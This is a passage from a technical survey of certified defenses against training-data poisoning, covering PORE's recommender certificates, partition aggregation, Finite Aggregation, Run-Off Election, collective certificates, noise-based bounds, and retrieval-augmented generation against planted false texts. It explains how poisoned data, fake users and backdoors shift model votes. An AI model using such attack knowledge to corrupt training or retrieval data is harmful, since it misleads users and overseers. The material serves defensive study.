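Each user's certificate relies on a bound for every film, and the site needs certificates for all its users. If each bound can fail with probability α′, the chance that at least one fails is at most α′ times the number of bounds. Setting α′ to α divided by the number of films and again by the number of users keeps the total error rate at or below α. This method, called the Bonferroni correction, does not require the errors to be independent, which matters because the same T base models serve every user.

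The table shows the loss from this division for B and C with 1,000 base models and α = 0.001. The vote shares are the same in every row.

| Bounds that must all hold | Error rate for each | B at least | C at most | Guaranteed lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 films, one user | 2 × 10^−4 | 0.298 | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| 1,682 films, one user | 5.9 × 10^−7 | 0.279 | 0.153 | 0.126 |
| 1,682 films, 1,000 users | 5.9 × 10^−10 | 0.262 | 0.168 | 0.094 |

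In the last row, the lead is too small to withstand even one replaced user. Still, the intervals widen slowly as the error rate falls. From the first row to the last, the error rate for each bound falls by a factor of more than 300,000, while the distance between B's lower bound and 0.35 grows by a factor of only 1.7. This slow widening is also why Jia and colleagues found that the certificates hardly depend on α once it is small. On their smallest dataset, reducing α from 0.001 to 0.0001 widens the intervals by only about 6%.

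The rest of the calculation is deterministic once the bounds are fixed, so if all the bounds hold, all the certificates are correct. Theorem 2 in PORE therefore states that the probability that at least one user's certificate is incorrect is at most α. This probability is over the defender's draw of subsamples and any randomness in training, and it does not depend on which attack follows.

The defender has to fix the set G of protected films before counting the votes. The films in a user's held-out ratings meet this condition. If G is instead a list that the votes produced, any film might need a lower or an upper bound, depending on the votes, so the defender should divide α by twice the number of films. This changes B's lower bound by only about 0.003 in the first row of the table.

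### The ideal vote and the deployed ensemble

The certificate describes a list ranked by exact selection probabilities, which is the outcome of a vote over all possible subsamples. The site instead shows its users a list based on the votes of T models. After an attack, it will train T new models on the poisoned data, and their vote counts will vary around the new selection probabilities.

Suppose the site uses 10,000 base models to certify that B stays ahead of C against two replaced users, but deploys only 1,000 models to save time. In the worst case, the attack lowers B to 0.252 and raises C to 0.198, so B is still ahead in the ideal vote, as certified. But among 1,000 retrained models, C would tie with B or overtake it about one time in 200. If the attack left B only just ahead, this could happen almost half the time.

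Jia and colleagues' work on noisy images includes a check for this problem. The check sorts the labels by votes and applies a binomial test to each pair of neighbours, from first and second place down to places k and k + 1. If every difference is significant at level α, the system outputs the top k labels, which match the ideal list with probability at least 1 − α. Otherwise it abstains. For example, 252 votes for B and 198 for C give a p-value of about 0.01, so the system would abstain at α = 0.001.

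PORE has no such check and shows the films with the most votes. A site could add one, but it would then sometimes show a list without a guarantee. The check designed for images would also abstain more often than necessary, because a near-tie between two films that are both safely on the list does not affect which films the user sees.

### Clean data or the data at hand

The PORE algorithm needs a clean rating matrix as input. Jia and colleagues suggest that this matrix may be a sample from the distribution of clean data. The resulting certificate is valid for that sample, but not for the ratings the site uses.

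The operators of a site rarely know that its ratings are clean, but they can still certify the current data against deletions. If at most m of the current users are fake, deleting them gives the clean dataset, so a certificate against up to m deletions also covers the clean data. In the running example, B stays ahead of C under any five deletions, so if up to five of the 1,000 users are fake, B would also lead C without them.

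For replacements, the same formula also works backwards, because undoing m replacements is itself an attack with m replacements. A certificate against insertions does not work backwards. If it is computed on poisoned ratings, it protects the current list against further fake users, even if earlier ones have already distorted that list.

### Recommendations without an attack

Jia and colleagues tested PORE on three sets of film ratings from the MovieLens website. MovieLens-100k has 943 users, 1,682 films and an average of 106 ratings per user. MovieLens-1M has 6,040 users, 3,952 films and an average of 166 ratings per user. MovieLens-10M has about ten million ratings. The base models learn from 75% of each user's ratings, and the films in the other 25% count as suitable recommendations for that user.

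The PORE experiments used two learning algorithms for the base models. Item-based Recommendation (IR) predicts a missing rating from the user's ratings of similar films. Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) learns to order films for each user. PORE's guarantee also covers randomized learning algorithms, so each base model's algorithm could be picked at random.

Without an attack, voting reduces accuracy little or not at all. The table compares one recommender trained on the whole dataset with an ensemble whose base models each learn from 300 users of MovieLens-100k or 1,000 users of MovieLens-1M. Each recommendation list contains ten films.

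| Method | 100k precision | 100k recall | 100k F1 | 1M precision | 1M recall | 1M F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR, single | 0.331 | 0.176 | 0.194 | 0.270 | 0.104 | 0.128 |
| IR, ensemble | 0.333 | 0.178 | 0.196 | 0.263 | 0.104 | 0.126 |
| BPR, single | 0.350 | 0.182 | 0.199 | 0.324 | 0.118 | 0.145 |
| BPR, ensemble | 0.352 | 0.173 | 0.193 | 0.363 | 0.119 | 0.152 |

Ensemble BPR on MovieLens-1M has clearly higher precision than the single model. These ensembles use larger subsamples than most of the experiments on robustness, where s is 200 and 500, and larger subsamples make the guarantee harder to obtain. On MovieLens-100k, a guarantee against one fake user requires a margin of 0.267 of the votes when s is 200, but 0.464 when s is 300. The comparison with the single model is still informative, because precision and recall without an attack were similar for all the values of s that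 Jia and colleagues tried.

### Guarantees under attack

By default, each base model recommends one film (b = 1), the list has ten films, α is 0.001, and the base algorithm is IR. The two smaller datasets use 100,000 base models. MovieLens-10M uses only 1,000, each trained on 5,000 users, because training on it takes more computation.

These settings limit what PORE can certify. Even in the best case for the defender, a unanimous vote for one film in G, PORE can certify that film against at most ten fake users on MovieLens-100k, as calculated in the previous section. The same calculation gives 27 for MovieLens-1M, which is less than half a percent of its users. With more fake users than that, the certified precision must be zero for every user.

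Jia and colleagues varied one parameter at a time:

- **Subsample size s.** Larger subsamples gave better guarantees against a few fake users but weaker ones against many. Base models trained on more users presumably agree more often, and each user also appears in more subsamples, but so do the fake ones.
- **Films per base model b.** Naming more films helped against one fake user, but with b = 1 some guarantees survived larger attacks. A larger b gives votes to more of the suitable films, but it also lets each poisoned model promote more outsiders.
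- **List length k.** Shorter lists had higher precision without an attack, but their certified precision fell faster as the number of fake users grew. Certified recall was higher for longer lists.
- **Number of base models T.** More models gave better certificates because the bounds were tighter. The quality of the list without an attack hardly changed, so a small ensemble is enough if the site does not need a certificate.

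Drawing users with or without repeats made little difference, as expected from the similar hit probabilities. IR and BPR also had similar certified results, except that BPR had higher certified precision on MovieLens-1M.

The PORE paper presents its certified results only as curves. Lai and colleagues give numbers for MovieLens-100k, where they compared PORE with their own method, which randomly drops users and ratings. They used an item-based recommender, lists of ten films, 100,000 samples and α = 0.01, and trained on 85% of the ratings. In their method, each fake user can rate at most ten films.

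| Fake users | PORE precision | PORE recall | Lai and colleagues, precision | Lai and colleagues, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.203 | 0.170 | 0.209 | 0.174 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.050 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.053 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

Without an attack, a PORE list has about two suitable films on average. With three fake users, the guaranteed minimum falls to an average of about one suitable film for every two lists, and with ten, to about one for every seven. Real attacks may do far less damage than these minimums suggest. Precision without an attack is lower than the 0.333 in the original experiments, at least partly because fewer ratings were held out, so fewer films count as suitable.

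Limiting each fake user to ten ratings raises certified precision by 45% against three fake users and by 20% against ten. However, genuine users in this dataset rate 106 films on average, and the stronger guarantee would not cover an attacker whose fake users rated that many.

Jia and colleagues also compared PORE with the direct extension of the bagging certificate. On MovieLens-10M, the extension certified nothing against even one fake user. More training could not have helped, because the extension requires a lead larger than the upper limit on selection probabilities described in the previous section.

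### How many models inform one user

Training time grows in proportion to both T and s. The base models can train in parallel, and IR is faster than BPR, but the total is still large. With 100,000 models of 200 users each, the defender processes 20 million user records for a site with 943 users, equivalent to 21,209 passes through the whole dataset.

This figure, Ts/n, is also the average number of base models that include a given user, and only those models vote on that user's list. The values for the default settings are below. MovieLens-10M has about 70,000 users and 10,700 films.

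| Dataset | Subsample size s | Base models T | Models that include a given user |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k | 200 | 100,000 | 21,209 |
| MovieLens-1M | 500 | 100,000 | 8,278 |
| MovieLens-10M | 5,000 | 1,000 | 71 |

Certifying image classifiers takes much less computation. Every base model votes on every image, so Jia and colleagues could use the same 1,000 models for all 10,000 test images and divide the error rate among images and labels.

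Seventy-one votes per user are very few for MovieLens-10M. Dividing α = 0.001 among all users and films leaves an error rate of about 1.3 × 10^−12 for each bound. A film that all 71 models choose has a lower bound of about 0.0275, while a film with no votes has an upper bound of 0.0270. One fake user adds a margin of 0.0055, or 0.00055 per film if ten outsiders share the votes. Even a unanimous favourite is therefore at the limit of what the defender can certify against one fake user.

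PORE nevertheless reports that it can derive guarantees on MovieLens-10M. The misprinted formula may explain this, because it would give films without votes an upper bound of zero instead of 0.0270. It is unclear whether the experiments used the formula as printed.

The defender could avoid most of this uncertainty. Bounds based on all 1,000 models allow for chance variation in how many subsamples include the subscriber, but the defender drew the subsamples and knows the exact number. If the bounds use only the 71 models whose subsamples include the subscriber, the unanimous favourite has a share of at least 0.68, and all other films together have at most 0.32. With a list of ten, PORE's condition would then protect the favourite against more than twenty fake users, with the same models and error rate.

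### Later certified systems

Lai and colleagues' method also labels the nodes of a network, where its advantage over bagging is much larger. In Cora-ML, a network with 2,995 nodes in seven classes, they allowed the attacker to add ten fake nodes with up to five links each before training. Their method provably gave the correct label to 55.4% of the test nodes. Bagging certified none, because its guarantee has to cover fake nodes with any number of links.

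More recent work has applied subsampling and voting to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions using texts found by a search. The attacker plants false texts in the searched collection. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) has the model process each retrieved text separately and then combines the results, so that a false text cannot affect how the others are processed. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, the system answered 71% correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 38%. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly and had no certified accuracy.

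*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms small groups of the retrieved texts instead. Its guarantee requires more than half of the possible groups to be free of false texts, so the hit probability must be below one half. If two of ten texts are false, 62% of all pairs are clean, but only 47% of groups of three are. The system can examine all 45 pairs, so it needs no statistical estimate. For larger numbers of texts, it draws a random sample of groups.

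The system represents each group as a vector and selects the one that has more than half of all groups within the smallest distance of it. It then passes an average of that group's texts, also in vector form, to the language model. The theorem limits how far false texts can move the selected group's vector, but a small movement might still change the answer. With 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, Tan and colleagues measured 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on MS MARCO, a collection of search questions. These results are for particular attacks and are not certified.

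Liu and colleagues' certificates for document rankings are doubtful for the reasons given earlier, but their measurements against real attacks do not depend on the proof. Hiding random words reduced the success rate of PRADA, an attack that substitutes words, from 57.4% to 16.7%. Ranking quality on MS MARCO fell by only 1% to 2%.

Some ranking systems do not need sampling. In *Beyond Covers and Titles*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) consider new, unwatched videos whose creators edit the cover and title to gain exposure. In their tests, such edits moved a video up by 32 percentage points in the rankings of users with unrelated interests. Their defence scores a new video mainly by its footage and puts a fixed cap on the influence of the cover and title. This cap gives an exact guarantee for each user against every possible edit, with no error rate to divide.

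The defence reduced the attack's gain by 81%. It also raised the share of relevant new videos among the top 100 from 11.3% to 17.0%, because the footage alone was a better guide to relevance than the footage, cover and title together. However, Wang and colleagues assume that the creator controls no other accounts and cannot add viewing data, so their guarantee does not cover the fake users that PORE was designed to defend against.

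## Fixed subsamples, where votes are counted instead of estimated

Random subsampling requires many models just to estimate the selection probabilities. If the defender fixes the subsamples in advance, only the models trained on them vote, so the defender can count the votes.

### One model for each part of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA), use a fixed rule to assign every training example to exactly one part. They train one base model on each part and output the label with the most votes. A changed example can affect only the model trained on its part. The proof again assumes that the attacker then controls that model, so an attack that touches c parts can move c votes. Each moved vote can narrow the winner's lead by two, so the winner is safe if

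2c ≤ (votes for the winner) − (votes for the runner-up)

If ties go to the runner-up, the lead must be greater than 2c.

The certificate has no error rate, and it applies to the exact models the system uses. However, training must be reproducible, because a model that votes differently after retraining would break the proof even without an attack. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part before training and fix the random seed.

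For every kind of attack, the certificate also applies to data that may already be poisoned. If two of the current users may be fake, removing them changes at most two parts, so a result certified against changes to any two parts would be the same without those users.

### Twenty parts and five films

Suppose the film site splits its 1,000 users into 20 parts of 50 and the models cast 9 votes for A, 7 for B, 2 for C, 1 for D and 1 for E. The list has two films, and ties go to the earlier letter.

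To remove a film from the list, the attacker needs C to overtake B. After two votes move from B to C, B still leads by 5 to 4. A third moved vote puts C ahead by 5 to 4. Both films therefore stay on the list if the attacker alters at most two parts.

To remove both films, the attacker must get two outsiders ahead of A and B:

| Parts touched | A | B | C | D | E | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
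| 0 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | A, B |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | A, C |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | C, D |

If an attack changes seven parts, A and B keep at least nine votes between them, so one of them has at least five. C and D have at most ten between them, so one of them has at most five and would lose a tie. At least one of the original films therefore survives any attack on seven parts, but some attack on eight removes both.

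### Why one replacement can touch two parts

Levine and Feizi assign each image to a part by adding up its pixel values and taking the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. This is a simple hash, a function that turns a record's content into a number. The result depends only on that image, so adding or removing other images never moves it to a different part. But if the attacker replaces an image, the new one may land in a different part from the old one. The training data for both parts' models then changes, so one replacement can change two votes.

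Assigning examples by their position in a list avoids this, since the new example takes the old one's place. But if the attacker deletes the first example, every later example moves up and may change parts. This method is therefore safe only if the attacker cannot change the order or number of examples.

When the attacker can change only labels, Levine and Feizi sort the images by pixel values and assign them to the parts in turn, so each changed label affects only one part. The parts are also equal in size, which improves the base models slightly. On MNIST with 1,200 parts, the method certified half of the test images against 485 changed labels, compared with 460 when it assigned the images by hash.

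*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies the same principle to networks, whose records are not independent. It assigns records using node features, which the attacker does not change, so each poisoned link or label affects only one part. A film site could similarly use permanent account numbers. Taking over an account and rewriting its ratings would then affect only one part, as would opening or deleting an account.

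### Comparison with random subsampling

The table gives the certified number of changes for the five films. The figures for random subsampling use s = 50, the same vote shares, and exact selection probabilities.

| Method and attack | Both A and B stay | A stays | At least one of A and B stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parts, inserting or deleting | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Fixed parts by position, replacing | 2 | 3 | 7 |
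| Fixed parts by hash, replacing | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Random subsamples, replacing | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Random subsamples, inserting | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Random subsamples, deleting | 5 | 8 | 23 |

Random subsampling does better than fixed parts against pure insertion and deletion. When a user leaves, the subsamples without that user can still be drawn, and their models vote as before. With fixed parts, one model must be retrained on 49 users instead of 50, and the proof makes no assumption about how it then votes.

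The exact selection probabilities are unknown. Estimating them with 1,000 random base models and an error rate of 0.001 lowers the figures for replacement from 2, 3 and 7 to 1, 2 and 5. The site with fixed parts certifies 2, 3 and 7 with 20 models, if it assigns users to parts by position or account number.

Fixed parts do worse than random subsamples against larger attacks. Because the parts don't overlap, the attacker can aim each change at a different one, so the share of affected models, ms/n, grows in proportion to m. Random subsamples often contain several changed examples, so the hit probability grows more slowly. Ten changes affect 50% of the fixed parts but only 40% of the random subsamples, and twenty changes affect all of the fixed parts but only 65% of the random subsamples. A unanimous vote for A therefore survives ten changes with fixed parts, compared with 13 replacements with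 random subsamples.

Levine and Feizi argue that this loss is small in practice. With 60,000 examples and 50 per model, 200 changed labels can affect 16.7% of the models trained on fixed parts and 15.4% of those trained on random subsamples. Estimation error can easily exceed that difference.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, report that DPA also does better in experiments. On CIFAR-10, it certified more than 46% of the test images against 10 poisoned examples and about 34% against 20, while random subsampling certified less than 40% and 25%, respectively. However, this advantage depends largely on how one counts the attack. The DPA figures count insertions and deletions, while those for random subsampling also cover replacements. Ten replacements count as 20 changes for DPA, so the fair comparison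 for ten replacements is 34% for DPA against somewhat less than 40% for random subsampling. On MNIST, DPA with 1,200 parts certified 86.5% against 100 replacements, while random subsampling certified 91.1%.

Fixed parts also conflict with PORE's rule that a base model recommends films only to users in its subsample. Each user is in exactly one part, so a single model would determine that user's list. The base models must instead accept ratings from users they were not trained on, as in the example above.

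### How many parts to use

With more parts, an attacker must alter more of them, but each model learns from fewer examples. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for DPA. The last column is the number of insertions and deletions that DPA can withstand on at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
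| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Handwritten digits are so easy to classify that 3,000 models trained on 20 images each still produce a good vote. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into more parts makes the models too weak. If the attacker can change only labels, the models can first learn useful features from all the images without their labels. With 1,000 parts, the vote is then 89.0% accurate, and for half of the test images it withstands 392 changed training labels.

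*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that this trade-off is unavoidable. It conjectures that if even the most data-efficient learner needs about s examples to predict correctly, no defence can tolerate more than roughly n/s poisoned examples. DPA with that learner would then be optimal up to a constant factor.

### Finite Aggregation

Wang and colleagues improve the certificate by letting the base models' training sets overlap. Their method, Finite Aggregation, splits the data into kd small parts, where k is the number of parts DPA would use, and sends each small part to d of kd base models. Every model still learns from about n/k examples, and one inserted or deleted example affects d of the kd models, the same share as in DPA.

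The improvement comes from knowing which models a change affects together. If the attacker wants C to overtake B, changing a model that votes for B can shift the lead by two, changing one that votes for a third film can shift it by one, and changing one that votes for C can't shift it at all. DPA must assume that every change affects a model that votes for B. With overlapping parts, the d models that share a small part often disagree, so even the most damaging change may shift the lead by less than two votes per affected model.

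For the film site, let d = 2. The users are now split into 40 small parts of 25, and each of the 40 models is trained on two small parts. Suppose the votes double, so B has 14 and C has 4. If some small parts each feed two models that both vote for B, changing a user in one of those parts can shift the lead by four, and three such changes may be enough to reverse it. If no small part feeds two models that both vote for B, each change can shift the lead by at most three, so B's lead of ten survives three changes instead of two.

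On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, Finite Aggregation raised the share of predictions that were both correct and certified against ten changes, from 46.4% to 50.3%, but it required 32 times as many models. As d grows, the method approaches random subsampling that includes each example independently with probability 1/k. Its certificate can be tighter than the usual one for random subsampling because it uses the votes of the models trained on each example, not just the overall vote shares.

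### Run-Off Election

DPA ignores how the models that vote for C, D or E would choose between A and B. Run-Off Election, the two-round voting method by Rezaei and colleagues, uses these preferences to choose a single label. In the second round, every model votes for whichever of the two leading labels it scores higher.

Suppose the four models that prefer C, D or E all rank A above B. In a simple vote, A leads B by 9 to 7 and is safe only if the attacker touches at most one part. In the second round, A leads by 13 to 7. Moving three votes from A to B leaves them tied at 10, and A wins the tie.

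The attacker can defeat A in either round, so the certificate is the smaller of two numbers: the number of changes needed to eliminate A in the first round, and the number needed for another label to reach the second round and beat A there.

The guarantee for the first round is that one named candidate stays in a top-2 list, the property in the "A stays" column above. Let i and j be the leads that two rival labels must overcome to push A out, counting one extra vote when A wins ties. A vote moved from A to one rival reduces that rival's lead to overcome by two and the other's by one. The number of changes needed is

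f(i, j) = 1 + min( f(i − 1, j − 2), f(i − 2, j − 1) )

as long as both i and j are at least 2. Otherwise it is half the larger lead, rounded up. For B and C, the leads are 3 and 8, which gives f(3, 8) = 4. An attacker can indeed move four votes from A to C, leaving A with 5, B with 7 and C with 6.

The second-round calculation finds how many changes each rival would need to beat A. B is already in the second round and needs four. C must first overtake B, which takes three changes, and then beat A. Suppose 14 of the 20 models rank A above C. Beating A then takes five changes, so C needs at least five in total. D and E each need at least four to overtake B. The smallest number is four, so Run-Off Election certifies A against three changes, compared with one for the simple vote.

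Adding the method to DPA raised the share of predictions that were both correct and certified by up to 4.7 percentage points on MNIST and 4.2 on CIFAR-10, with no extra training. For CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, training took about three hours, compared with 47 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16. Accuracy without an attack can drop slightly because models that are unreliable on an image also vote in the second round.

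Rezaei and colleagues also report a gain over Finite Aggregation on CIFAR-10, from 19.9% to 47.6% against 20 changes. Almost all of it comes from a separate modification, training 32 networks on each part and averaging their scores, which reaches 47.0% without the run-off. The size of that effect is puzzling, because 16 networks per part gave only 26.0%, and on traffic signs going from 16 to 32 changed the results by less than one point.

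*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) uses the same two-part certificate for models that each see all the examples but only some of their features. Its guarantee covers changes to a few features in the training data, in the input at prediction time, or in both.

### One attack against many predictions

A collective certificate gives an upper limit on how many predictions a single attack can change. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* computes this limit with an integer programme, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each base model has a variable that is 1 if the attack alters its training data and 0 otherwise. The programme maximises the number of test predictions that the affected models could overturn, while the attack budget limits how many models can be affected. In one experiment, 20 models classified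 10,000 records about bank customers. When each prediction was considered separately, 401 were vulnerable to a single insertion or deletion, but no one insertion or deletion could change more than 282 of them.

Finding an exact solution takes too long for large test sets, so the method divides the predictions into groups, solves each group and adds up the results. The sum is still a valid upper limit because it lets the attacker use a different attack for each group.

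The method also needs a limit on how many subsamples each example appears in. Drawing 50 fixed subsamples at random does not ensure this. If each contains 1,000 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, images appear in one subsample on average, but about two dozen will be in six or more by chance. An attacker who poisons five of these could affect more than half of the models.

Hash bagging avoids such concentrations. It assigns examples to parts with a hash function, as DPA does, and repeats the split with other hash functions if the defender wants more models. Three splits of the film site's users give 60 models, each trained on about 50 users, and one inserted user enters the training data of exactly three models. With one split, hash bagging is the same as DPA.

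The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test predictions that provably remain correct with 50 models.

| Insertions and deletions | Random fixed subsamples, one attack on all | Hash bagging, separate attacks | Hash bagging, one attack on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 58.6% | 61.5% |
| 10 | 0% | 47.1% | 51.1% |

Hashing accounts for most of the improvement, and the joint calculation adds three or four points.

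Ghitu and Wicker apply the idea to conversations with language models. An attack counts as successful only if the attacker can maintain the harmful change over several turns, so the same poisoned examples must work in every turn. An integer programme then gives a stronger guarantee than treating each turn separately. Running a whole ensemble for every word is slow, which they regard as an open problem.

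### What this would mean for many users' lists

For recommended lists, a collective certificate could bound the number of subscribers whose lists an attack can change. Suppose two subscribers each have votes of 9, 7, 2, 1 and 1, though perhaps for different films. An attack on three parts can change either list only if all three parts are among the seven that vote for that subscriber's second film. If the two groups of seven share at most two parts, no attack on three parts can change both lists, even though each list is vulnerable on its own.

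The site could do this calculation for all its subscribers at once. With 20 parts, there are only 1,140 ways to choose three, so a computer could check every choice and count the lists that each could change. To study the promotion of one film, it would count only the lists that the film could enter, which gives an upper limit on the film's audience after the attack. For more parts or larger attacks, the site would need an integer programme.

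### How many changes it takes to move a vote

All these methods assume that one changed example is enough to control a model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates, for each part, how many labels the attacker must change to make its model choose a given class. It then finds the combination of model changes that alters the result with the fewest label changes.

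If the attacker had to change at least six labels to turn any model from B to C, breaking up the list of A and B in that way would take 18 changes instead of three. When the output is a single label, the combined problem can be simplified by considering one rival at a time. This works because, if another class takes the lead along the way, making that class win takes no more changes than making the chosen rival win. The problem then becomes a form of the knapsack problem, which a computer can solve quickly here.

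This changes the choice of how many parts to use. On CIFAR-10, ten parts withstood up to 26.5% more label changes than 1,000 parts with the usual assumption, by the median over the test images. Larger parts now help both because their models are more accurate and because it takes more label changes to flip each model's vote. The exact calculation applies only to changed labels and to idealised, infinitely wide neural networks. For ordinary networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues use looser bounds on how far changed labels can move the model's parameters.

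## Where the bounds are loose

Apart from the label calculation just described, every certificate so far assumes that one changed example in a subsample gives the attacker full control of the model trained on it. This assumption causes most of the remaining looseness. Joint bounds, more base models and collective certificates all reduce looseness from other sources, but they don't remove this assumption.

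### One changed example, one captured model

The premise is sound because the defender knows only how the base models voted. Those votes could have come from a learning algorithm that searches its subsample for one particular record and copies the answer from it. Unless the defender can rule out such an algorithm, the proof must allow for it. The nearest-neighbour recommender described earlier is an ordinary algorithm that does exactly this. Chen and colleagues call the assumption "conservative but reasonable" because they place no restrictions on the neural network, and they note that a single example can greatly affect even a simple model such as logistic regression.

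Most algorithms, however, average over many examples, so one user in a subsample of 50 will rarely decide the outcome. Suppose the film site could prove that a base model keeps its vote unless its subsample contains at least two replaced users. With twelve replaced users, 46% of the subsamples contain at least one, but only 11.7% contain two or more. B's lead of 0.25 over C would then survive twelve replacements instead of two.

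By comparison, removing the rounding terms from the bagging certificate, as Chen and colleagues do, gains almost nothing.

A defender can relax the premise only with a limit on how far each example can change or some knowledge of the learning algorithm.

### Limits on how far each example can change

If an attacker can alter each training image only slightly, random noise can hide the alteration. The defender draws a subsample, adds fresh noise to every image in it and trains the base model on the result. A subsample with a slightly altered image then looks much like one with the original image, so the base model's vote cannot depend heavily on the alteration.

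Rose and Oprea turn this into a bound by grouping the subsamples by the number c of changed examples they contain. Write P(c) for the probability of drawing c changed examples, and δ(c) for the largest total variation distance between the noisy versions of such a subsample before and after the attack. The share of the votes that the attacker can move is then at most

P(1)·δ(1) + P(2)·δ(2) + … + P(s)·δ(s)

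Without noise, every δ(c) is 1 and the sum is the hit probability Δ. The theorem holds for all f-divergences, a family of measures that includes the total variation distance and the hockey-stick divergences.

In their worked example, the defender draws with repeats and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and the attacker can move each image by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. Moving c images by ε each moves the whole subsample by ε√c, which gives

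δ(c) = 2Φ(ε√c / 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, as before. The number c has a binomial distribution with s draws and probability m/n.

The table shows the formula's results for MNIST with Rose and Oprea's settings, s = 100 and σ = 0.5, when an attacker alters 300 of the 60,000 images but none of their labels.

| Each image can move by | δ(1) | Votes the attacker can move | Lead that is always enough |
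|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.165 | 0.329 |
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.285 | 0.569 |
| 2 | 0.954 | 0.380 | 0.760 |
| any distance | 1 | 0.394 | 0.788 |

This explains why Rose and Oprea found a large gain on MNIST at a distance of 1 but almost none at 2. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a distance of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to shift all 784 pixels by 0.036. An attacker who can swap in a different digit can make much larger changes. More noise would help only up to a point, since σ has to grow in proportion to ε and the digits eventually become unreadable. Rose and Oprea recommend plain subsampling in that case. Even moderate noise reduced accuracy when there was no attack, compared with plain subsampling.

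The full certificate also uses hockey-stick divergences, which help most when the vote is nearly unanimous. With plain subsampling, even a unanimous vote is unsafe once Δ reaches one half. Gaussian noise removes this ceiling because any noisy subsample that could come from the poisoned data could also have come from the clean data, although perhaps with a tiny probability. An outcome with probability zero before the attack therefore still has probability zero afterwards. This is how noise in both images and labels could certify some predictions on the digits 1 and 7 beyond the ceiling, as described earlier.

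On most tasks, label noise adds too little protection to justify the harm it does to training. If the attacker can change labels, the defender has to randomise them too, because otherwise a changed label reveals the altered example and δ(1) returns to 1. In the experiments, each label kept its original value with probability 0.9. Three of the 30 labels in a subsample were then wrong on average, yet a single changed label still had a δ(1) of 0.8 with two classes and 0.89 with ten. An image remains recognisable when all of its hundreds of pixels are slightly wrong, but its label is the model's only information about what the image shows.

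Noise is even less suitable for film ratings. In PORE, a fake user can rate all 1,682 films in the smallest MovieLens dataset. If ratings run from 0 to 1, such a user can differ from a genuine one by a distance of √1682, or about 41. Reducing δ(1) to 0.683 would take noise with a standard deviation more than twenty times the width of the rating scale. Randomly dropping ratings, as Lai and colleagues do, suits this problem better, but it requires a limit on the number of ratings per fake user. A site that enforced this limit by ignoring all but ten ratings from each account would discard most of its genuine data. Rose and Oprea's analysis also covers only replaced examples, not inserted ones such as fake accounts.

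Noise does allow certificates against backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters both the training data and the input at prediction time. Subsampling alone offers no protection, because every base model receives the altered input. If the attacker can move that input by a distance of ε′, √(ε²c + ε′²) replaces ε√c in the formula for δ(c). On the digits 1 and 7, subsampling with noise kept a certified accuracy of over 45% when 2% of the training images were poisoned. RAB, an earlier defence that adds noise to the full training set, certified nothing beyond 0.5%. At 2%, RAB's noise has to mask the changes to all 260 altered images, while a subsample of 100 images contains about two of them.

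According to Rose and Oprea, Saxena and colleagues train models on N fixed parts of the data, pick one model at random, and add noise only to the input at prediction time. An attack that reaches r of the N parts fully controls r/N of the picks, and the noise protects the rest. The defender trains each model once and can reuse it for any number of certificates.

Rose and Oprea identify two ways their method loses precision. First, it covers every distribution of subsamples within certain divergences of the clean one, including distributions that no poisoned dataset could produce. This loses no precision if the defender knows the exact hockey-stick divergence for every β and, beyond that, only the vote shares. Second, the bound above compares subsamples position by position, as if the base model's output could depend on which positions the defender had drawn. If an attacker swapped the records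 of two users, for example, the distribution of random subsamples would stay the same, but the bound would count two changed users.

The loss equals the extra information that the drawn positions would reveal. It is zero for plain subsampling when all records are distinct, because the records then reveal the positions. Noise obscures the positions, so the bound can be too cautious. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) earlier combined subsampling with random flips of feature values and labels to defend against attackers who change a limited number of features in each example. Rose and Oprea show that the BagFlip certificate makes the same comparison by position, so its models may be more robust than the certificate can establish.

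### Knowledge of the learning algorithm

For some algorithms, the effect of one training example is easy to bound. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the K training examples most similar to the input and takes a vote among their labels. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows that m changes to the training set can replace at most m of these K neighbours. As with DPA, the winning label cannot change if 2m is less than its lead in votes. The proof requires no subsamples, estimated probabilities or error rate.

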